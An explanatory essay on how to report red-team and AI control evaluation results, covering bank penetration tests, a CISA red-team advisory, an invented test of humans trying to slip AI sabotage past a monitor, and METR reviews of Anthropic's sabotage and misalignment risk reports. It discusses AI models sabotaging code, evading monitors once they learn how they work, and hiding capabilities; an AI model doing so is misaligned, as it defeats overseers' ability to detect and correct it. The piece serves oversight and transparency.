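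Without the entry, the bank might truthfully report that "the testers reached the payment system", which makes its defences sound worthless, or that "the testers failed to break in", which is much too comforting. The entry gives both parts of the result: "The testers did not get in during three weeks of trying. Once the bank had given them an employee's account, they reached the payment system in 18 days, and nobody responded."

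The two halves matter for different decisions. Suppose the board thinks an attacker with a year to try has a 30 per cent chance of getting in and, once inside, an 80 per cent chance of reaching the payment system. The chance of doing both is 0.30 × 0.80, or 24 per cent. Halving the first figure with better outer defences would reduce this to 12 per cent. Cutting the second to 20 per cent with better internal controls would instead reduce it to 6 per cent. One attempt at each stage isn't enough to estimate these percentages, but the board can use the test to see which figure to worry about.

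The multiplication also assumes that an attacker who got in unaided would be in the same position as the testers on day 22. But a real break-in might have set off an alarm that giving the testers a laptop did not, or it might have given the attacker a better starting point than an ordinary account.

When a finding "depends" on a leg-up, the testers needed that help to reach the weakness, but the weakness may have been there for years. The bank should fix the unanswered alarm even if no one could have reached the payment system from outside.

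### Scope and causes

A bank that tests its payment system but not its trading system can truthfully announce a successful test. DORA's rules make such a gap harder to hide. Before the test, the firm has to list all of its critical or important functions, say which ones the test will cover, and give a reason for each choice. The European Commission also requires those reasons in the final summary, so the authority can see what the firm tested and what it left out.

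The company in the invented AI case could state its scope in three sentences: "We tested whether one AI model could sabotage our internal code without the monitor noticing. We did not test data theft or several models working together, because we had no realistic way to stage them. The red team had two days." Readers would then be much less likely to take "the monitor held" to mean that the model was under control in general. The ECB similarly calls tests under its TIBER framework "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Firms normally repeat them only every three years.

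The rules also require both teams to analyse the root causes of successful attacks instead of reporting a single score. In the invented bank, "nobody answered the alarm" is a finding, but the cause could be that the alarm goes off 50 times a day, that the night shift was one person short, or that staff thought another department was responsible. Each cause needs a different fix, and a score of 7 out of 10 would not distinguish between them.

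However, the binding list requires a root-cause analysis only of attacks that succeeded. If an attack failed, the firm doesn't have to explain whether the defence was strong or the red team was weak, which is what a reader most needs to know before trusting the result. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) partly fills this gap by asking firms to highlight strong controls that the testers could not get past.

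### Two organisations and one red team

On 25 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an account of two red-team tests it had run at the same time, one on Organisation A, which provides government services, and one on Organisation B, a water utility. The methods were nearly identical, according to *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body.

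News reports summed up the results differently. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) presented the two tests as one success and one failure, while *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) presented both as failures. The leg-up given to the red team explains most of the disagreement.

At Organisation B, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security staff isolated their computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, ending the unaided attack. Employees who knew about the test then gave the red team a machine with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the attack. The red team used it to take control of the network and reach sensitive business systems and cloud services. The defenders caught the red team again on a machine that led towards the network running the utility's equipment. Starks writes that the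 defenders foiled these later attempts, but the CISA passage he quotes shows that the red team gained extensive access first.

This leg-up cancelled a success by the defenders so that CISA could find out what would have happened if they had failed. It did not make up for a shortage of time or money. Organisation B therefore deserves full credit for the first stage. Its weak internal controls are still a serious problem, because a real attacker could keep sending emails until the staff missed one.

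The red team needed no such help at Organisation A. It got in, reached all the business systems it targeted, and read the security staff's emails to check whether they had noticed, which they had not. If CISA had published only scores, readers would have learned that the red team fully compromised two organisations out of two, or that one out of two stopped the first break-in. Organisation A could not have worked out what to change from either figure.

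According to the written account, Organisation A's software raised alarms about the red team, but they were buried under thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe. Staff eventually looked at some of the real ones, could not work out who owned the system, and marked them as false. Paganini adds that the organisation had several security centres that could not see each other's alarms, and no written procedure for passing a problem upwards. With so many alarms already, buying another detection tool would probably have made matters worse.

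Both organisations had underestimated the risks in their cloud services, and neither had a way to cancel stolen login tokens. Organisation B's quick response is no reason for it to ignore these faults.

Comparing two cases can suggest causes but not prove them, because the organisations presumably differed in many ways besides the number of false alarms, and the account doesn't show which difference mattered most. To learn how much the false alarms mattered, someone would have to cut them at Organisation A and test it again. The pair may also be unusual, since organisations volunteer for these tests and CISA, which seldom publishes the results, may have chosen two that made a good lesson.

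### Where the rules fall short

Outsiders rarely see any of the TIBER-EU documents. The testers must use a code name, leave the firm's name out of their report and keep a register of every copy. This secrecy is reasonable because the report describes how to break into a bank. But it means the rules for honest reporting mainly help the firm and its authority, and a journalist can't check whether either followed them.

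A firm might show outsiders the attestation, in which the authority confirms that the test followed the rules. The attestation must include the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and whether the firm used its own employees as testers, but it need not include whether the testers reached their goals. A bank that advertises its attestation has therefore shown that it took a test, but not that it passed.

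Another problem is that the tested firm chooses and pays the testers, who may hope for another contract, and writes the summary that the authority reads. To limit the damage, the authority has to approve the plan and the summary, and its test manager must at least be able to read the full red-team report at the firm's offices. The firm must also hire outside testers for at least one test in three. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to consider keeping test managers out of the supervision of the same firm during the test. A firm is probably more willing to help the testers find its weaknesses if the person watching is not also its supervisor.

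Firms can also start to treat complete paperwork as the goal. The attestation depends on the procedure, so a firm can get one even after a terrible result, which removes one temptation to cheat. But a firm that does the minimum can get the same attestation as one that makes its test as demanding as possible. An entry such as "Leg-ups granted: one account" completes the form but leaves out when the testers got the account and what they had failed to do before that.

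### What AI evaluators do and what they leave out

AI evaluators already follow some of these rules. AISI reported that the models in Zero Energy had more access than it had planned. A bank's testers would also have to declare this. AISI published GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alongside the Astra models' successes. After the incident of July 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis, so readers could compare the evaluator's account with the developer's.

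Reports tend to leave out what the red team failed to do before it got help. In Zero Energy, the models had the extra access from the start, so there was no earlier failure to record and no way to tell which later steps depended on that access. Nobody could write a blue-team report either, because the network had no security staff. In a control evaluation, the engineers who run the monitor could write one, using its logs to explain whether each attempt raised an alarm and whether anyone acted on it.

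Suppose the company in the invented case had withheld the document about the monitor for the first ten of the specialists' 30 attempts. The specialists might have won one of those ten and 17 of the remaining 20. The total would still be 18, but readers would know that the red team won 10 per cent of attempts without the document and 85 per cent with it. Knowing this would have narrowed the disagreement between the committee member and the board member.

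Some of that improvement could come from practice. The company could allow for this by giving the document to half of the specialists at the start and keeping the two groups apart, though groups of three are very small.

AI companies also have reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a red team beat a monitor could help someone else beat it. But they can usually describe the help the red team received without describing the attack. The sentence "The red team received a document about the monitor after ten attempts" reveals almost nothing about how to beat the monitor, and it is what a reader most needs to know to interpret the 18 wins.

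## Writing and checking a summary of the result

The company in the invented case now has to tell its board, and perhaps a regulator and the press, what happened. Most of these readers will see no more than one page, so the conditions have to fit on it.

### A one-page template

The template below has seven fields, most of them based on a rule from wargaming, penetration testing or the reporting table in Kaur's paper.

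| Field | What to write | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | One sentence that the test could have shown to be false, naming the attacker and the harm | Kaur; penetration testing (scope) |
| Advantages and handicaps | What the red team had that a real attacker would lack, and the reverse, with reasons | Penetration testing (leg-up records); wargaming (log of changes) |
| Result | Wins and attempts as whole numbers, the interval, and who judged | Kaur |
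| Result without the main advantage | The same figures, or "not run" | Wargaming (variants of a base case) |
| What the result supports | The strongest claim that the design of the test allows | Kaur |
| What it does not support | The wrong conclusions that readers are most likely to draw, and anything left untested | Penetration testing (goals missed, functions left out); wargaming (never "validated") |
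| What would change the conclusion | A finding that would make the writer withdraw or revise it | AI reporting standards |

Testers should write the first field and draft the last one before the test starts. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose a claim that suits the result. Kaur recommends registering the types of harm and the decision criteria in advance for the same reason. Testers can enter "Not run" in the fourth field, but they shouldn't leave it blank, because a reader couldn't tell whether they skipped the comparison or left out a result they disliked.

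Kaur designed a table of 22 fields for tests in which the red team found nothing. Testers complete it once for each model and type of harm. Some fields give details of the count, such as the exact number of harmful results and what the testers treated as one trial. Others record the inputs to the likelihood ratio, including how often the red team beats a positive control. A board doesn't need all 22 fields, but the testers should put them in an annex.

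Testers already have most of this information but seldom publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one measurement with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine disclosures included enough information for readers to judge how independent the trials were.

Kaur's "claim licensed" field is the most worth copying, because it makes the writer match the claim to the size of the test. Testers who want evidence that a model gives harmful answers 0.5 per cent of the time, and not 1 per cent, need 458 prompts without a harmful answer to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If both rates are ten times smaller, they need 4,602. A company with 520 prompts and no harmful answers can therefore claim a tenfold shift in the first case. If the harm would occur about once in 10,000 prompts, Kaur would let the company claim only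 an upper limit of one in 174, which sounds much weaker than "we observed no harmful outputs".

### How the template compares with STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests that use a fixed set of questions to measure a model's chemical and biological abilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its checklist has six parts: the threat, how the testers built and scored the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared that performance with, and how they interpret the result.

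Much of the template has a counterpart in STREAM. Under STREAM, developers state which safety measures were active, how many times they ran the test, how uncertain the figures are and what happened under alternative conditions. They also state what would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they wrote that down beforehand. The template's last field comes from this.

STREAM has no field for help given to the attacker, because it covers sets of questions, which have no attacker. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. Extending it to control evaluations would take a bigger change, because STREAM would need new fields for the real attacker, the red team and the differences between them.

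Two of STREAM's items would improve the template if there were room: any notable disagreement about what the result means, and how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release. A board might trust a conclusion less if it knew the safety team had only an afternoon to reach it.

Outsiders can also use the STREAM checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three model reports from that spring, published before the standard existed, against it to find where changes would help readers most. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself, so a report can meet the standard even if the test was poor.

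### The invented test on one page

Because the six specialists have already read the document about the monitor, the company hires eight other people with similar experience to find out how much it mattered. The new group never sees the document and wins 2 of 40 attempts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The monitor we use today would stop an AI model from sabotaging our internal software |
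| Advantages and handicaps | Six specialists had a document explaining the monitor. A real model might learn as much on the job, but we don't know that it would. They had two days, and a real model would have months |
| Result | 18 wins in 30 attempts, or 60% (95% interval 41% to 77%). Each person made five attempts. Two engineers who had not worked on the monitor judged them |
| Result without the main advantage | 2 wins in 40 attempts, or 5% (95% interval 1% to 17%), by eight other specialists who also had two days and made five attempts each |
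| What the result supports | The monitor is weak against skilled people who know how it works, and did much better against people who don't |
| What it does not support | Any figure for how often sabotage would succeed in real use. We did not measure how often a model would try, or how often it would know enough to succeed |
| What would change the conclusion | Evidence that the second group was less skilled, or many more wins by a group that had more time but no document |

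The intervals treat the attempts as independent, and the page should say so in a note.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups. If the document made no difference and the attempts were independent, the first group would get at least 18 of the 20 wins only about once in 2.3 million tests. Halving all the numbers, to 9 wins in 15 attempts and 1 in 20, roughly allows for differences between people. A gap that large would still appear only about once in 1,800 tests.

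The company can't rule out from the arithmetic that the first six people were simply better at this. It could check by giving the second group the document and letting them try again. If they then won about 60 per cent of the time, the document would be the likely reason, although their earlier practice might have helped. If they still hardly ever won, the company might have hired a weaker team, and the 5 per cent would be much less reassuring.

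Adding the two groups together gives 20 wins in 70 attempts, or 29 per cent. This figure doesn't describe either kind of attacker, because it depends on how many attempts the company happened to give each group. If people with the document had made 100 attempts and people without it the same 40, the combined rate would have been about 44 per cent, with no change in the monitor or the attackers.

### Three headlines

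The headline "AI sabotage monitor fails six times out of ten" would be misleading. The number is right for the first group, but the headline leaves out the document and makes it sound as if sabotage were happening and succeeding every day.

"Company's monitor stops 95 per cent of AI sabotage" is too reassuring, although its number is also right. The writer has used only the more flattering result. No AI model took part in the test, so the monitor has not stopped any AI sabotage. With only 40 attempts, the true figure for this kind of attacker could easily be 85 per cent.

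A sound headline would be "AI monitor stopped most test attacks, except by people told how it works". Little is lost by leaving out the percentages, because neither means much without its conditions. "Test" shows that the attacks were staged, "people" shows who attacked, and "told how it works" gives the condition that made the difference. A headline writer who wants a number could use "18 of 30" with the same condition attached.

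### An 80-word summary

> The company tested whether its monitor would stop an AI model from sabotaging internal software. Two groups of people played the model, and each group had two days. Six specialists who had a document explaining the monitor succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts. Eight others without it succeeded in 2 of 40. The monitor is therefore weak against an attacker who knows how it works. The test does not show whether a real model would learn how the monitor works, or how often one would attempt sabotage.

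The summary mentions the document in the same sentence as the 18 wins, and it puts the time limit last because readers need that condition least. It gives counts because "18 of 30" suggests a small test, whereas "60 per cent" could come from thousands of attempts. If there is room for a few more words, the intervals should be added next.

The four words "People played the model" prevent a common misunderstanding, that an AI model tried to sabotage the company. The writer also calls the monitor "weak" against a particular attacker instead of saying that it "failed", because it stopped 12 of the 30 attempts even though the attackers knew how it worked.

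The board's decision depends on the sentence about what the test doesn't show, even though it may look like a routine caveat. If a model could learn how the monitor works from the files it handles every day, the company should fix the monitor before letting the model work unsupervised. If it couldn't, protecting the document might be enough for now.

### When the conditions are secret

The company can't publish the document, partly because it could end up in a future AI model's training data. But if the company publishes only the test result, outsiders have to trust its account of what the result means.

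A partial solution is to describe the help by category, without details, as the one-page summary does with the document. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise from March 2026 in this way. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The description gives the size and scope of the test but no details of the vulnerabilities. Another sentence on the tester's access would have made it more useful at little risk.

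Readers still can't judge from a category how much the help mattered. They can get a good idea from the second group's result, which doesn't reveal any of the document. Would-be saboteurs could also learn from it that a description of the monitor is worth stealing, but most would have guessed that already.

The company can also show everything to a reviewer whom outsiders trust. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Such a reviewer could confirm that the specialists had no help other than the document and that nobody had discarded any attempts.

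Whoever writes or reviews the public version can also state whether the missing information matters to the conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that, except where noted, no other redacted information "was important to our conclusions". A reader who trusts METR can treat the public evidence as close to complete.

### What METR's reviews add

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR agreed with this rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could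 see what was withheld from the public.

For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more work. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This admission is useful because a model that nobody had used yet would have no such record.

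In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section, on the risk from AI models automating research. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the report didn't give enough evidence for it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Outsiders who were not convinced by the public report therefore judged its evidence correctly.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that by August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that section of Anthropic's report for METR in October 2026, and their best guess was that "low" was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"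 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

"Independent reviewer agrees that risk is low" would be an accurate headline but a poor summary of this review, because it omits that the agreement rests on the models' limited capabilities. The agreement might not hold for the next model, even if the safeguards stay the same. It also depends on knowing what the models can do, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

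Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have corrected for this, because they could not tell from the public version whether the missing examples made the monitoring look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback and kept its conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Anthropic was therefore giving outside evaluators deep access, including employee-like access for a team from METR, and having them publish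 their evidence and conclusions. The October reviewers had started work under the older arrangement and did not have that access.

A reviewer who gets more access can't always give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers that the redactions matter a great deal, which is much better than not knowing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement.

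A reviewer with access can also catch a public summary that is true but unhelpful. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts from August of how much AI was speeding up its research. The company publicly put the effect at "not yet" a factor of 2, but its private central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference bears on the company's own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

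In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that private review is enough. The science of whether AI systems might escape human control is young, and reviewers have no settled methods to apply. Companies also don't make standardised claims that someone could simply verify. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

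The objection is strong where the reviewer has to make a judgement, such as whether a catastrophic risk is low or very low, because an equally careful reviewer might disagree and outsiders would have no way to decide between them. It is much weaker for facts that a reviewer can settle from the logs, such as whether the specialists won 18 attempts, whether they had any other help and whether anyone dropped a bad run. A company that wants outsiders to rely on a private review should therefore ask the reviewer to list the facts they checked separately from their opinions.

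### Ten minutes with a press release

1. Find the number of attempts behind each percentage. If the release gives only a percentage, it might be 3 out of 5.
2. Find out who or what played the attacker, and whether a real attacker or a real AI model was involved at all.
3. Look for any help the attacker had, usually in the second half or the notes. Then look for a result without that help.
4. Check whether the figure is an average, the best run or the worst case.
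5. Circle "failed", "safe", "validated" and "will". For each, ask what the testers actually observed.
6. See who ran the test, who judged it and who wrote the release. They may all work for the company that made the safeguard.
7. If an outside reviewer agreed, look for the reason, what the reviewer could see and whether the redactions mattered.
8. Try to complete this sentence: "With [this help], [these attackers] succeeded in [this many] of [this many] attempts against [this defence]." If the release doesn't contain enough to fill the gaps, ask the press office before repeating the percentage.
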